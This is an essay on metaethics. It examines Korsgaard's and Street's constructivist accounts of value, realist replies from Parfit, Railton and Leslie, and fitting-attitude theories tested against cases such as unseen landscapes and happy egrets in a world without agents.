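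In Korsgaard's later version, food and freedom from pain are good for Nadia before she chooses them. By choosing them, she treats what is good for her as good absolutely, which means that it is worth pursuing and that other people should respect her pursuit of it. Her choice confers this absolute goodness in response to what is already good for her, so it need not be arbitrary. A follower of Moore will still ask why anyone must choose relief from pain for it to be good absolutely.

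### Headaches, manure and blue paint

Even if choosing does confer value, the chooser may not have to be valuable. Langton points out that people who paint things blue do not have to be blue, and that chicken manure can produce good roses. Allen Wood, another interpreter of Kant, warns against confusing what makes good things exist with what makes them good. Manure helps explain why there are roses, but not why they are worth having, so it is not quite the right example.

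A headache is a better counterexample. It explains why a painkiller is worth taking, not just why the painkiller exists, but the headache is not worth having. A Kantian may answer that the painkiller gets its value from the person whose head hurts. But then we need a reason to think that people, unlike headaches, must be valuable to make other things valuable. That reason can't be the general principle that a source of value must be valuable, because the headache shows that the principle is false.

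Wood compares value with authority. If we treat someone's recommendations as authoritative, we must respect that person's authority. This is plausible for a doctor, but only because she knows facts about illness that don't depend on what she recommends. Langton notes that the comparison suits Wood, who is a realist about value, better than it suits Korsgaard.

Korsgaard now says she does not need the general principle. She argues that valuing a person means giving weight to that person's choices and interests. Someone who visits her father in hospital but ignores everything he asks for does not value him much. So if Nadia gives weight to her own interests simply because they are hers, she already values herself.

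This is an improvement because it depends on what valuing a person involves, not on what sources of value must be like. But it applies only to people who pursue things because they are in their own interests. An astronomer who studies galaxies because they are fascinating, and who would be just as pleased if a rival made the discovery, may not be giving any weight to herself. Even so, she presumably does some things in her own interests, such as going to the dentist when she has a toothache, and that may be enough for Korsgaard's argument.

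### Why value anyone else?

People who value their own intelligence may protect and develop it without caring about anyone else's. Korsgaard accepts that if humanity were only a valuable property of this kind, someone might value it only in herself. She argues that humanity is more like citizenship. If I say that I may vote because I am a citizen, I must accept that other citizens may vote too. In the same way, if Nadia's humanity entitles her to make her ends count, everyone else's humanity entitles them to do the same.

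Kant imagined a Kingdom of Ends, a community in which all rational beings make the laws. Korsgaard compares using force on people to taking away their vote, and deceiving them to tampering with their ballot. She also compares drinking too much, which violates a duty to oneself, to going to the polls drunk.

The comparison assumes that Nadia claims something from other people, but a consistent egoist might not. He could treat his ends as reasons for him, accept that other people's ends are reasons for them, and compete, as a chess player tries to win without thinking that her opponent ought to help her. Korsgaard replies that we make laws for ourselves whenever we choose. Someone who decides to write a book commits herself to working on it on days when she would prefer not to. But a rule that binds my future self does not obviously bind my neighbour, or give my neighbour's ends any claim on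 me. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan, 2025) reports a similar objection from Paul Guyer, who argues that people who create values have no evident reason to respect the values others create, unless we have already built morality into the idea of a rational agent.

In her 1996 book *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She argues that people get reasons from their roles, such as parent, friend or teacher, and that a being that reflects on what to do needs some such role to have reasons at all. According to *Valuing humanity*, the last steps are that nobody can see these roles as valuable without valuing life as a rational agent, and that valuing such a life means valuing one's own humanity. Korsgaard recognises that this version, too, needs a further step before it can support morality.

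### Valuable, or only valued?

Even if Nadia has to attribute value to herself and everyone else, it may not follow that they have it. A castaway may need to believe in rescue to keep going, but his need is not evidence that rescue will come. Erkan also reports a related objection from Andrea Sangiovanni, that if valuing something consists in endorsing it on reflection, we cannot infer that the endorsing is itself valuable.

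Korsgaard's answer depends on her view of what value is. In 1986 she was inclined to think that humanity has something like intrinsic value. She later came to think that valuing explains value, so there is no independent fact about our worth that our attitudes could get wrong, as the castaway is wrong about the ship. On this later view, her argument concludes that nobody can value anything without valuing themselves. A realist could accept this and still ask whether people really are valuable.

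Langton illustrates a problem with Korsgaard's view through the case of Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who studied Kant's work and wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair ended badly. In a second letter, she described a "vast emptiness" inside and around her and said she wanted only to shorten her life. She saw no value in anything, including herself. Langton argues that if people have value only because they value themselves, Maria had none and was right to think so.

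Korsgaard could reply that Maria still valued herself to some extent. Maria asked Kant for something to relieve the emptiness, and people who seek relief from their own suffering treat themselves as mattering. Korsgaard could also say that other people's choices commit them to valuing Maria. Both replies are reasonable, but they make Maria's worth depend on someone's attitude. Most people would say that she mattered whatever she or anyone else thought, which counts in favour of Langton's view.

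Erkan tries to repair the argument to explain why it is wrong to override people's choices for their own good. Erkan grants that whatever confers value need not be valuable, and starts instead from Langton's suggestion that if people confer value on themselves, that value could still be intrinsic. It would depend on an act of valuing, but a person could have it while existing entirely alone. Erkan then argues that agents who act for a reason must recognise the same reason in similar circumstances, and must treat their own abilities to reflect and choose as having an authority that does not come from anything else. In doing so, they concede that these abilities have a value of their own. Erkan adds that other people have the same abilities, and that values become objective when members of a society share and recognise them.

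This version explains better than the original how one person's values come to count for others, but it does not answer Langton's main objection. She raised the idea of self-conferred value to show that a value can be both intrinsic and subjective. She also argued that agreement does not make a value objective. If something is good only because we all love it, its goodness still depends on us. Erkan notes that, on Korsgaard's view, a society in which everyone was as despondent as Maria would contain no values, and the repaired version does not avoid this result.

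### From people to other animals

Kant thought that animals without reason are mere things. Korsgaard agrees with him that only human beings can reflect on their reasons and so act morally or immorally, but she denies that this makes us superior. When John Stuart Mill claims that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, she asks who it would be better for. Pigs love rooting in straw and cannot enjoy poetry, so a pig that never reads a poem misses nothing. People can value their moral nature without looking down on pigs, just as a man can value being a father without thinking badly of men who have no children.

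She also argues that we must treat other animals as ends in themselves. When Nadia eats, rests or takes a painkiller, she treats her natural interests as worth pursuing. Many of these interests don't depend on her being rational, and a fox shares them. Only a rational being can ask whether such interests are good absolutely, but if they are, the same is true for every being that has them. So when Nadia chooses to satisfy her needs, she values herself as a being for whom things can go well or badly, and a fox is such a being too.

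Critics object that a person may value her animal nature only because it belongs to a rational being. Similarly, a football club can consistently pay for its players' knee operations and refuse to pay for anyone else's. The objection is especially strong against Korsgaard because her original argument made the power of rational choice the condition of all other value. It would be natural to conclude from this that hunger and pain matter only in someone who has that power.

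Korsgaard has replied that nothing in the argument requires this restriction, and that hardly anyone could sincerely accept it. If you were about to lose your reason permanently and could decide now whether someone would torture you afterwards, it would be very strange not to care. This example is not conclusive, because people also care what happens to their own corpses without inferring that all corpses matter. But most people also think that pain is bad for a stranger with severe dementia who can no longer reason about anything, and that case does not involve their own future.

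These cases make the restriction hard to believe. But they persuade us because pain seems bad for whoever feels it, and we can believe that without first working out what rational choice presupposes. The extension to animals is therefore more plausible than Korsgaard's argument for it.

### Being good for oneself

Other philosophers in the Kantian tradition, including Joseph Raz and David Velleman, argue that what is good for people matters only because people matter. They draw an analogy with instrumental value. Spreading false reports about an election may help white nationalists, but that gives nobody a reason to do it, because their cause is bad. Likewise, they say, music that enriches a person's life would have no value unless the person had value.

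Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, rejects the second step. Listening to music is good because it enlarges the listener's imagination and understanding, and that explanation is complete without any claim about her own worth. A means needs a worthwhile end, but listening to music is not a means to the listener in the way that a lie is a means to winning an election. Theunissen had earlier accepted that people must be valuable if what is good for them is to matter, but she now thinks this does not follow.

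Theunissen still believes that people are valuable, but for a different reason. She holds that to be valuable is to be able to benefit something or someone, and that people can benefit themselves by valuing things such as friendship, work and music and organising their lives around them, which is how human beings live well. People are also good for one another, but she does not base their worth on this, because a person should not matter only for the part they play in someone else's life.

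Theunissen's account deals with Maria better than Korsgaard's does. Theunissen is a realist about what is good for people, so friendship could be good for Maria even if she no longer wanted it. On this account, a person's worth depends on the capacity to value things, which someone who currently values nothing may still have.

One difficulty is that a person might devote himself to cruelty and enjoy it. Theunissen has to say that this is not really good for him. She gives the example of a friend who gets in touch only when he needs something. We wish he cared about us, partly for his sake, because he is missing the pleasure of friendship. This reasoning is convincing for a selfish friend, but less so for a cruel man who is kind to his family. She admits that her view of what is good for people is ambitious.

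Theunissen also answers an objection she credits to Regan: if something is good only for Nadia, it is unclear why it should give anyone else a reason to act. She takes Thomas Nagel's point that we all have reason to want a person to have food and shelter, whoever she is, and extends it to personal projects. Nagel thought that one person's ambition to climb Kilimanjaro gives other people no such reason. Theunissen replies that we can all recognise the skill, trust and self-reliance involved in the climb as good for a human being. But Regan could say that we would then be valuing skill and trust as good without qualification, and that their being good for the climber would no longer explain our reason to help.

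### From valuers to life

Even when extended to animals, Korsgaard's argument covers only beings that can experience their lives as going well or badly. That includes a fox in a trap and probably a conscious machine that could suffer, but not bacteria. If the argument is sound, anyone who chooses ends must treat such beings as ends in themselves. It does not follow that a universe is better for containing more of them, since respecting other people's votes does not require anyone to increase the number of voters. It also does not follow that their lives are good. Maria's life was miserable even though she had the same claim to respect as a happy person.

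Theunissen's account gives biological life a larger role. She applies "good for" mainly to living things, including plants, and accepts that what is good for any living thing in its own right matters to us. On this account, all value depends on actual or possible benefit to something, usually a living thing. But if her reply to Raz and Velleman is correct, a tree can benefit from sunlight without being valuable itself.

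## Did value begin when living things began to value?

If things are valuable because living beings value them, then there was a time when nothing was valuable. Street (2006) accepts this in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. In her view, living things then began to value because creatures that valued certain things tended to survive, not because they had noticed that anything was valuable. Korsgaard also thinks that the good came into existence with life. Both are constructivists, but Street argues from the effect of evolution on our beliefs about value, and Korsgaard from what it is to be an animal. They also disagree about whether there is anything that every valuer must value.

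### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street argues against realism about value. Realists can accept that Hitler's depravity depended partly on his own attitudes, since he would not have been morally depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. But they think that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever anyone thinks about it, even after long reflection.

Street's argument starts from beliefs that are common in almost every culture: that survival is worth pursuing, that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that people should repay kindness. We could have believed the opposite, but a creature that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. She thinks natural selection worked on simpler tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks, rather than on moral beliefs themselves, and that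 these tendencies later influenced what people judged on reflection. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about infanticide would probably be different.

Realists then have to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths they believe in. If there is no relation, Street says, forming beliefs about value is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might reach the truth, but only by luck, so most of our beliefs about value would probably be false.

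Another possibility is that natural selection favoured ancestors who could detect value truths, much as it favoured those who could detect predators. Street calls this the tracking account, treats it as a scientific hypothesis, and thinks a rival hypothesis is better. On the rival account, judging that something is worth doing gets an animal to do it, just as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the thought was true. This account is simpler because it does not rely on value truths. It also explains tendencies that many people reject on reflection, such as favouring one's own group, which the tracking account cannot explain as responses to value truths.

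The same argument does not undermine our beliefs about fires and predators. To explain why it helps to believe there is a fire nearby, we have to mention the fire, which could burn us. An independent truth about value cannot physically affect us in this way.

Constructivists escape the dilemma by putting attitudes before value truths. Evolution, along with culture and much else, gave people their first attitudes, and value truths depend on which of those attitudes survive scrutiny in light of the others. So it is no coincidence that broken bones are bad and that we evolved to think so.

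Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that if there are independent truths about value, we probably know few of them. Street rejects realism because she finds that much ignorance implausible, so a realist willing to be very sceptical can accept her reasoning and remain a realist. Few realists are willing to be that sceptical, since most are confident that cruelty is wrong.

### Can realists explain the match?

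Some realists reply that people can correct their evolved biases through reflection. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But she points out that we can only test value judgements against other value judgements, so if evolution distorted nearly all of them, we are using distorted judgements to correct distorted judgements. Her answer is strong if evolution distorted all judgements equally. A realist might say that it distorted some less than others, and that concern for distant strangers, for instance, owes more to argument than to reproductive advantage. The realist would still need some reason to think that the less distorted judgements are the true ones.

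Perhaps the ability to grasp value truths is a by-product of more general abilities, like the ability to do astrophysics, which our ancestors did not need either. Street replies that astrophysics refines abilities that our ancestors already used to detect physical facts. She says an ability suited to grasping independent value truths would have had to arise by accident, which is as unlikely as an eye arising that way. Her reply assumes that grasping value truths takes a specialised ability, so realists who think ordinary reasoning is enough will not accept the comparison with the eye.

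Another reply accepts that our ancestors detected no truths about value but denies that the match is a coincidence. Suppose that survival is usually good. Natural selection tends to produce creatures that judge their survival to be good, and their judgement will then be true, although they never detected its truth. The goodness of survival is what philosophers call a third factor, because it connects what evolution promotes with what is true. David Enoch has defended a reply of this kind. It shows a gap in Street's argument that tracking is the only relation a realist can offer.

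The realist, however, has to start by assuming that survival is good, which evolution would have led us to believe whether or not it was true. Realists can reply that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on it at some point. But intelligent insects that evolved to value only their colony could assume that its success is good and use the same reasoning to conclude that evolution had led them to the truth. The third factor explains how our beliefs could be true without luck, but it gives us no reason to trust our starting point over theirs.

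Naturalist realists hold that value facts are natural facts, as water is H₂O, and evolution certainly equipped us to detect some natural facts. Street asks how we know which natural facts are value facts. We have to rely on judgements such as that Hitler was depraved, and the same question about evolution applies to those judgements. She exempts naturalists who think our attitudes determine which natural facts count as value facts, because by her definition they are not realists. Timothy Williamson answered her criticism of naturalists in *Good as Usual* (2025). In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues that even if Williamson is right and we know many independent truths about what we ought to do, knowing them does not settle what to do.

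Street argues that the dilemma does not threaten her own theory, even though an evolved mind produced it too. She says an alien with completely different values could reach the same theory by the same arguments, so the theory does not rest on the values evolution gave us.

### Does pain need someone to mind it?

Pain is the realist's most promising example. Evolution explains why cuts and burns hurt, and pain seems bad in itself, whatever anyone thinks about value. Street considers only the claim that a person's pain gives that person a reason to stop it, because this is the hardest version for her to deny. She then asks whether a sensation counts as pain only if it bothers the person who feels it.

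If being in pain does not require disliking the sensation, someone could feel pain and enjoy it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that stops the sensation from bothering him, and then another that makes him like it. He has good reason to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to end it. If realists insist that it does, they face the Darwinian dilemma again. Animals that enjoyed the feeling of breaking bones would have left few descendants, so evolution would have made us think such feelings bad whether or not they are.

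If a sensation must bother someone to be a pain, its badness depends on the sufferer's unreflective wish to be rid of it, which is an evaluative attitude. Street concludes that even the badness of pain depends on our attitudes.

A realist can accept the second option without giving up much. Hitler's depravity also depended on his attitudes, and Street allows that realists can say so. Similarly, minding a sensation may be part of what makes it a pain, while the principle that such pain is bad is true whatever anyone thinks of the principle. Street's argument is good evidence that bad pain requires beings that mind things, but weaker evidence that their attitudes make it true that pain is bad.

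### How valuers can be wrong

Street holds that people can be wrong about what is valuable even if valuing comes first. On the constructivist view she describes, a person has a reason to do something if they would judge that they have one after bringing all their value judgements into balance with one another and with the facts. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, quotes a later formulation in which value is a "construction" of the attitude of valuing. Something is valuable when its value follows from the point of view of a creature that already values things.

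Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains the view with Street's example of two very simple organisms. One values only its survival and the other only its death. Each comes across a poisonous plant without knowing it is poisonous. The first has a reason not to eat the plant and the second has a reason to eat it, so both can be wrong about what to do. But neither is wrong to value what it values, because it has no other value that could count against that one.

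Creatures with many values can also be wrong about those values. Suppose a man thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of his own group. If this belief would not survive comparison with everything else he cares about, it is false by his own standards. Street can therefore say that value, once it existed, became partly independent of valuing. People can now come to value something because they recognise that it is valuable, even though valuing came first.

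The comparison has to follow some rules, and a constructivist cannot treat them as independent truths about value. Street answers that they are part of what valuing is. If Joe thinks he absolutely must be home by midnight, knows that only the last train will get him there, and sees no reason at all to catch it, he does not really think he must be home. This is plausible for means and ends but less so for conflicts between values, where Street holds that we should start from the values we hold most strongly. Greif objects that someone who starts from a weaker value may be reasoning badly but is still valuing. If he is right, Street needs at least one rule about how people ought to reason that does not come from the nature of valuing.

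Greif also doubts that Street can tell a mistaken judgement from a change of mind. Alex values both smoking and his future health. If he says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking, he may be underrating his health, or he may have stopped caring about it. His other behaviour can help show which. If he hides his cigarettes from his doctor and keeps trying to give up, he probably still cares. A more troubling objection is that mistakes can create their own justification. If Alex wrongly concludes that his other values count against looking after his health, and therefore stops caring about it, his new values determine his reasons from then on.

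### From functional goods to final goods

Korsgaard's account in *Précis of fellow creatures* starts with what she calls functional goodness. A car is good when it can do what cars are for, and clean petrol is good for the car because it helps the car do this. Following Aristotle, Korsgaard extends functional goodness to living things. An organism's function is to keep itself alive and reproduce, so water and light are functionally good for a dandelion, even if nobody designed it for this purpose.

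A final good is an end of action, something that a creature pursues. Dandelions have no ends, but animals perceive and move through their surroundings, and they could not look after themselves unless some things attracted them and others repelled them. A hungry fox wants food, which is functionally good for it, and takes getting food as its end. Korsgaard (2020) concludes in *The Origin of the Good and Our Animal Nature* that an animal is a being that functions by caring about its own condition, and that final goods exist because there are such beings.

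Korsgaard thinks that a creature's final good involves both how it is doing and how its life feels. A person in Nozick's experience machine feels wonderful but is out of touch with reality. Someone else might be loved and successful but wrongly believe that everyone despises him and that his work has failed. Neither life seems fully good. She infers that a creature must be able to experience its final good as good, and that this experience is part of what makes the good complete.

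Functional goods appeared with the first organisms, but final goods appeared only with animals. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, taken from a book she was still writing in September 2025, Korsgaard condenses this history by saying that the good, and with it all value, came into existence with life. She also explains there that being good for "someone" means, at least primarily, being good for a human being or an animal. On that reading, value is much younger than life, since living things existed for billions of years before animals did. Value is also younger than life on Street's account, because a bacterium that merely reacts to chemicals does not value anything. Both philosophers therefore make value depend on valuers, and on life only because the valuers they discuss are alive.

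When Korsgaard writes that "life itself is the good", she means that a healthy life is good for the creature living it. She reasons that a creature's good is to function well, and that functioning well is the same as living its life. Although the phrase sounds like Conroy's axiom, she does not mean that a universe is better for containing more life.

Functioning well may not always be good for the creature. A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies at about the time they hatch. She is functioning well as an octopus, since this is how octopuses reproduce, but it is hard to believe that starving is good for her. Korsgaard could say that the octopus is pursuing an end of her own, since nothing forces her to guard the eggs. But then the end seems to be good for her because she cares about it, and her function adds little to the explanation.

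### Why everything good must be good for someone

Korsgaard calls value "tethered", meaning that whatever is good must be good for someone and whatever is important must be important to someone. If so, it makes no sense to say that people simply matter more than other animals, because there is no point of view from which to rank them.

Korsgaard's main argument is against Moore, who thought that calling something good for someone could mean only that the thing is good and she has it, or that it is good that she has it. Korsgaard objects that the first meaning cannot explain why carrots are good for rabbits but not for cats. If a carrot were simply a good thing, any animal that had one would benefit. The second meaning, she argues, gets the explanation backwards. It is good that a lonely man should find friends because friends would be good for him.

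This is convincing about carrots and friends, but a follower of Moore could accept it and still think that some things are good without benefiting anyone. Moore meant his unseen landscape as an example. Korsgaard can rule it out only if every kind of goodness works like the goodness of friendship, and her examples cannot establish that.

She still thinks we can call things good without qualification. She thinks we do this when we decide that an end is worth pursuing by means that are right. A steady aim is good for someone who hopes to become an assassin, but that gives us no reason to help him develop one.

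If whatever is good must be good for someone, goodness cannot be added up across individuals. Suppose Adam and Bella have 6 units of happiness each, and moving some chocolate from Adam to Bella would leave him with 5 and her with 9. The total would rise from 12 to 14, but there is no person Adam-plus-Bella for whom this is better. Korsgaard also agrees with the philosopher John Taurek that numbers alone do not give us a reason to save five strangers instead of one. Many people will take this as evidence against her theory. It can explain why a rescuer who could easily save all six should do so, since the rescuer would owe it to each of them, but not why five deaths are worse than one.

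### What must every valuer value?

Street and Korsgaard agree that there would be no value without valuers. They disagree mainly about how much follows from merely being a valuer. Maclure calls their positions Humean and Kantian constructivism, respectively.

| | Street | Korsgaard |
|---|---|---|
| Must every valuer value itself? | no | yes |
| Do all rational agents have the same basic moral obligations? | only if their values happen to support them | yes |
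| Does pain itself give the sufferer a reason to end it? | almost always, because the sufferer minds it | no, pain is how the sufferer perceives some other reason |

Korsgaard thinks that every animal necessarily treats its own good as worth pursuing, and that for rational beings this leads to obligations to others. Street thinks that nothing so specific follows from valuing alone. If we had evolved like social insects, we might have cared a great deal about the community and seen our own survival as good only when it was useful to others. She later argued against Korsgaard by imagining an intelligent creature of this kind, which eats and avoids injury only for the sake of its queen and colony and regards itself as a tool.

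Such a creature seems possible, and it would value things without valuing itself as an end, so Street's position is stronger than Korsgaard's on this point. Korsgaard's description fits most of the animals we know, but that may be because natural selection tends to eliminate solitary animals that don't look after themselves. The drawback of Street's view is that our most basic moral beliefs could have been quite different, and would then have been true for us.

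Maclure, who defends a version of Street's view, argues that values can be contingent and still robust. Money exists only because people accept it, but no individual can make it worthless by refusing to believe in it. Similarly, one person cannot abolish the principle that all human beings have equal dignity. This explains why morality does not feel like a matter of taste. The comparison with money is less reassuring if a whole society gives up the principle, because a currency that everybody rejects is worthless.

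### Regretting a past self

Greif considers a man who once belonged to the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. If the man was not misinformed about anything when he was a member, and none of his other values counted strongly against his racism, then on Street's view he had no decisive reason to leave. But his regret seems to involve the thought that he did have one, so Greif concludes that on this view the regret must be mistaken. He argues that we likewise cannot judge our future selves if their values will be very different from ours, and so cannot properly decide what sort of people to become.

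He overstates the problem about the future. My reasons for acting today depend on what I value today, and I can value things that will happen long after I have changed. A woman who hates cruelty has a reason not to join a group that would make her cruel, even if she would be content after joining.

Street's view has more difficulty with past actions. She can say that the former Klansman is right, by his present values, to hate what he did, and that it was bad for his victims by their values, but not that he had a decisive reason to act differently at the time. People who feel remorse usually believe they had such a reason, so her view requires them to give up that belief.

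Value before people existed is easier to explain. A dinosaur with a broken leg minded the pain, and that is enough to make the pain bad from the dinosaur's point of view, even though no one could yet say it was bad.

### A perfectly coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He makes no mistakes about the facts, and all his values are consistent with one another. Greif points out that, on Street's view, this Caligula has most reason to torture people and is therefore right to do so.

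Street accepts that he would have reason to do it. She doubts any human could be like this, since real sadists usually have other attachments that conflict with their cruelty. She insists that the rest of us would have every reason to stop him and lock him up. Both points are fair, and the second matters because nothing in her theory requires us to respect reasons we find monstrous. But most people think Caligula is making a mistake about how to treat others, and she has to deny that he is.

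Korsgaard thinks that valuing his own interests commits Caligula to valuing his victims' interests too. But he could reply, as a consistent egoist would, that their interests are reasons only for them. Realists can say that he is mistaken without such an argument, because they think his victims' suffering gives him a reason to stop, no matter what he values. This is an advantage of realism, although realists still have to explain how we know that suffering gives such reasons.

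### Two worlds with no one in common

If two worlds have no inhabitants in common, and everyone in the first is happy while everyone in the second is miserable, most people would call the first world better. But if everything better must be better for someone, it is hard to say whom the happy world is better for. The miserable inhabitants would not be better off in the happy world, because they would not be in it. Korsgaard raised this problem for her own view in *On Having a Good* (2014), and the selections from *The Natural History of the Good* discuss it at length.

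She compares a world whose population suits its resources, where people are well fed and live in democracies, with an overcrowded world of poverty, tyranny and pollution. Considered as two imaginary worlds, she says, neither is better. We can compare them when we ask which one we would create if we could. Anyone who creates sentient beings has a duty to "whoever gets created" to make the world as good for them as possible. The happy world is better for whoever gets created, though not for any particular individual.

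People often have duties to whoever fills a certain role. Parents, for example, have duties to their children before they know who those children will be. Korsgaard uses the same idea to explain why we should limit climate change for the sake of future people. If everyone saved electricity by going to bed at sunset, couples would conceive different children, so the change would not make any particular future person better off. But we can still owe a habitable planet to whoever will live on it.

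Her solution works well for these two worlds, but it has trouble with an empty one. Suppose a creator can make either Pit, where suffering outweighs happiness, or nothing. A duty to do one's best for the beings one creates does not forbid creating Pit, if Pit is the best those beings could have. Korsgaard could add a duty not to create anyone whose life would be bad. But a creator who obeyed that duty would create nobody, so there would be nobody to whom the duty was owed.

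Korsgaard also holds, unexpectedly, that the happy world is better because a creator ought to choose it, not the other way around. If chance alone determined which of the two populations would evolve on a distant planet, many people would hope for the happy one and think they had good reason to, although nobody would be making a choice. Korsgaard replies that there is no such thing as what should happen, only what someone should do, so this hope amounts to knowing what we would choose if it were up to us. Her reply ranks the worlds correctly, but it leaves out that we would choose the happy one because of how good life would be for the people in it, which could also be our reason for hoping for it.

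## Can value be independent of those who value?

Street and Korsgaard both trace value to valuers, whereas realists hold that some value claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. Even so, many realists find no value in a universe without valuers.

### Realists who find nothing good in a lifeless world

Sidgwick thought that the axioms of ethics were self-evident truths and that nobody's wishes could alter them. He also thought that nothing was good apart from consciousness. These views are consistent, because a pleasure cannot exist without a mind but may be good whatever anyone thinks of it.

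The ascetics in some community might all despise the pleasure they cannot help taking in the sun's warmth. A hedonist who is also a realist would say that this pleasure is good and that the ascetics are wrong about it. If no creature that feels had ever existed, the same hedonist would say that the world contained nothing good. The two verdicts differ because only the first world contains pleasure, and neither depends on anyone's opinion of it.

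Realism does not settle which verdict on Moore's two worlds is right. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin quote the environmental philosopher John O'Neill and his co-authors, who say that rejecting realism does not rule out intrinsic value in non-human things, and "neither do realist positions rule it in". Realists and non-realists can each accept or deny that a world no one sees has value. In 1903 Moore, a realist, found value in an unseen landscape, while Sidgwick, also a realist, did not. James traced value to demands and found none in a purely material universe, but an expressivist who cherishes wild places can call an unseen canyon good.

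Peter Railton, who thinks that facts about value are natural facts, agreed with Sidgwick about lifeless worlds. "Facts and Values" (1986) argues that good and bad would have no place in a universe of stones, because nothing matters to stones. Adding people makes value possible. On Railton's account, what is good for a person is roughly what she would want her actual self to pursue if she were fully informed and fully rational. Another of his articles from that year gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him whatever he thinks. Similarly, it is a fact that hay nourishes cows and not people, although nothing would be nourishing if nothing ate.

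Whether Railton's account is a form of realism depends on the definition. It refers to what an idealised Lonnie would want, so people who reserve "realism" for views on which value is independent even of hypothetical attitudes will probably not count Railton as a realist. He also thought that nothing could be good for a person if it would not appeal to her even when she was rational and aware. The realist hedonist rejects this condition and holds that the sunshine is good for the ascetics even if no amount of information could make them want it.

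### Truths that need nothing to exist

Derek Parfit rejected Railton's naturalism. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that there are irreducible truths about reasons, for example that we have reason to avoid future agony, and that these truths have no ontological implications. He meant that they can be true without any special object or property existing, either in space and time or in some other realm. He compared them to mathematical truths. In an earlier essay, "Why Anything? Why This?", he remarked that 9 would still have been divisible by 3 if nothing had ever existed.

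Parfit's view answers part of James's argument about the material universe, because it implies that a truth about what is better does not need anything in the universe to make it true. Critics find this hard to understand because they think a truth about reasons must be about something. Parfit could reply that "there are no stars" would be true of an empty universe, even though nothing would exist to make it true. This shows that some truths do not depend on anything existing, but claims about reasons may be different, because a claim that we have a reason is not a claim that something is missing.

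Parfit's view does not imply that anything in a lifeless world is good. It concerns how claims about value can be true, and one true claim might be that nothing is good except conscious experience.

Unlike Parfit, the philosopher John Leslie argued, beginning with *Value and Existence* (1979), that truths about value bring things into existence. He held that the universe exists because it is good that it should. In his view, the ethical need for something good was enough to produce it, without a creator to act on that need. He found the idea in Plato, who described the Good as the source of the existence of everything else. Leslie reasoned that some facts about value would hold even if nothing existed. For instance, it would be good that there was no world full of people in agony.

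On this view, value came before everything else, including valuers. J. L. Mackie, a philosopher who doubted that there are objective values, objected to Leslie that the needs we know about have effects only when someone notices them and acts. A hungry child's need for food does not put food on the table. Leslie could answer that ordinary causes cannot explain why there is anything at all, so the explanation has to be of an unfamiliar kind. But the amount of suffering in the world is also evidence against his view. Leslie later proposed that reality consists of infinitely many minds, each thinking of everything worth thinking about, and that our universe is one of the things they think of. Parfit took Leslie's view seriously but doubted that our world could be even the least good part of the best possible universe. Realists about value do not need Leslie's view, because a claim about value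 can be true without making anything happen.

### Value as what it is fitting to favour

Moore thought that goodness was a basic property that nobody could explain in other terms. Others think that a thing is good because people do, or would, respond to it in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes a position between these two, which explains goodness by what people's responses ought to be. Its simplest formula is:

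*x* is good if and only if it is fitting to favour *x*.

"Favouring" covers wanting, admiring, cherishing and being glad of something, and an attitude is fitting when its object merits it. If a demon will kill you unless you admire a cup of mud, you have a reason to admire the mud if you can, but the mud still does not merit admiration. Whether an attitude is fitting also does not depend on what people actually favour, so someone can accept the formula without thinking that valuing makes things good. Orsi's *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods* quotes a similar definition from Parfit. Roughly, a thing is good if facts about its nature would in certain situations give someone strong reasons to respond to it positively.

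The formula also offers an answer to Geach and Thomson, who doubted that anything could be just plain good. Such doubters usually accept that some things merit admiration or gladness, and the formula explains plain goodness in those terms. A common objection is that this gets the explanation backwards, since friendship seems to merit our favour because it is good. Defenders reply that their order is simpler because it needs only one basic relation, an attitude's fitting its object, whereas the reverse order has to treat the admirable, the lovable, the shameful and many other values as separate basic facts.

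People who accept the formula can still disagree about a lifeless world. Someone who thinks that only happiness merits favour will find nothing good there. The formula also helps to distinguish admiring a canyon on a dead planet, which nobody will ever see, from being glad that it exists. Admiration may be fitting, which would make the canyon admirable, even if gladness is not. Readers who imagine Moore's beautiful world may feel sure that it is fitting to admire it, and confuse this with its being fitting to be glad that it exists.

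### Happy egrets and nobody to be glad of them

The formula seems to require somebody who can do the favouring. Bykvist (2009), in *No good fit*, argued that some good states of affairs are never fitting to favour, because favouring them would be impossible or irrational. His main example is a world with happy egrets but no past, present or future agents. "Agents" here means beings that can intentionally bring about a state of affairs, so an egret catching a fish does not count. The egrets' happiness is surely good, but each of the usual ways of favouring it seems to fail in some slight variation of the example.

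| Way of favouring | The good state of affairs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing it about on purpose | happy egrets, but never any agents | whoever did so would be an agent |
| Pursuing it or being disposed to choose it | happy egrets, but never any agents | nobody could possibly bring it about |
| Taking a kind of pleasure in it that requires it to be real | happy egrets, but nobody who takes pleasure in anything | the pleasure would make it unreal |
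| Taking a kind of pleasure in it that requires believing in it | happy egrets, but never any believers | the belief would make itself false |

(In the third row the egrets feel pleasure, but they are not pleased *that* anything is so.)

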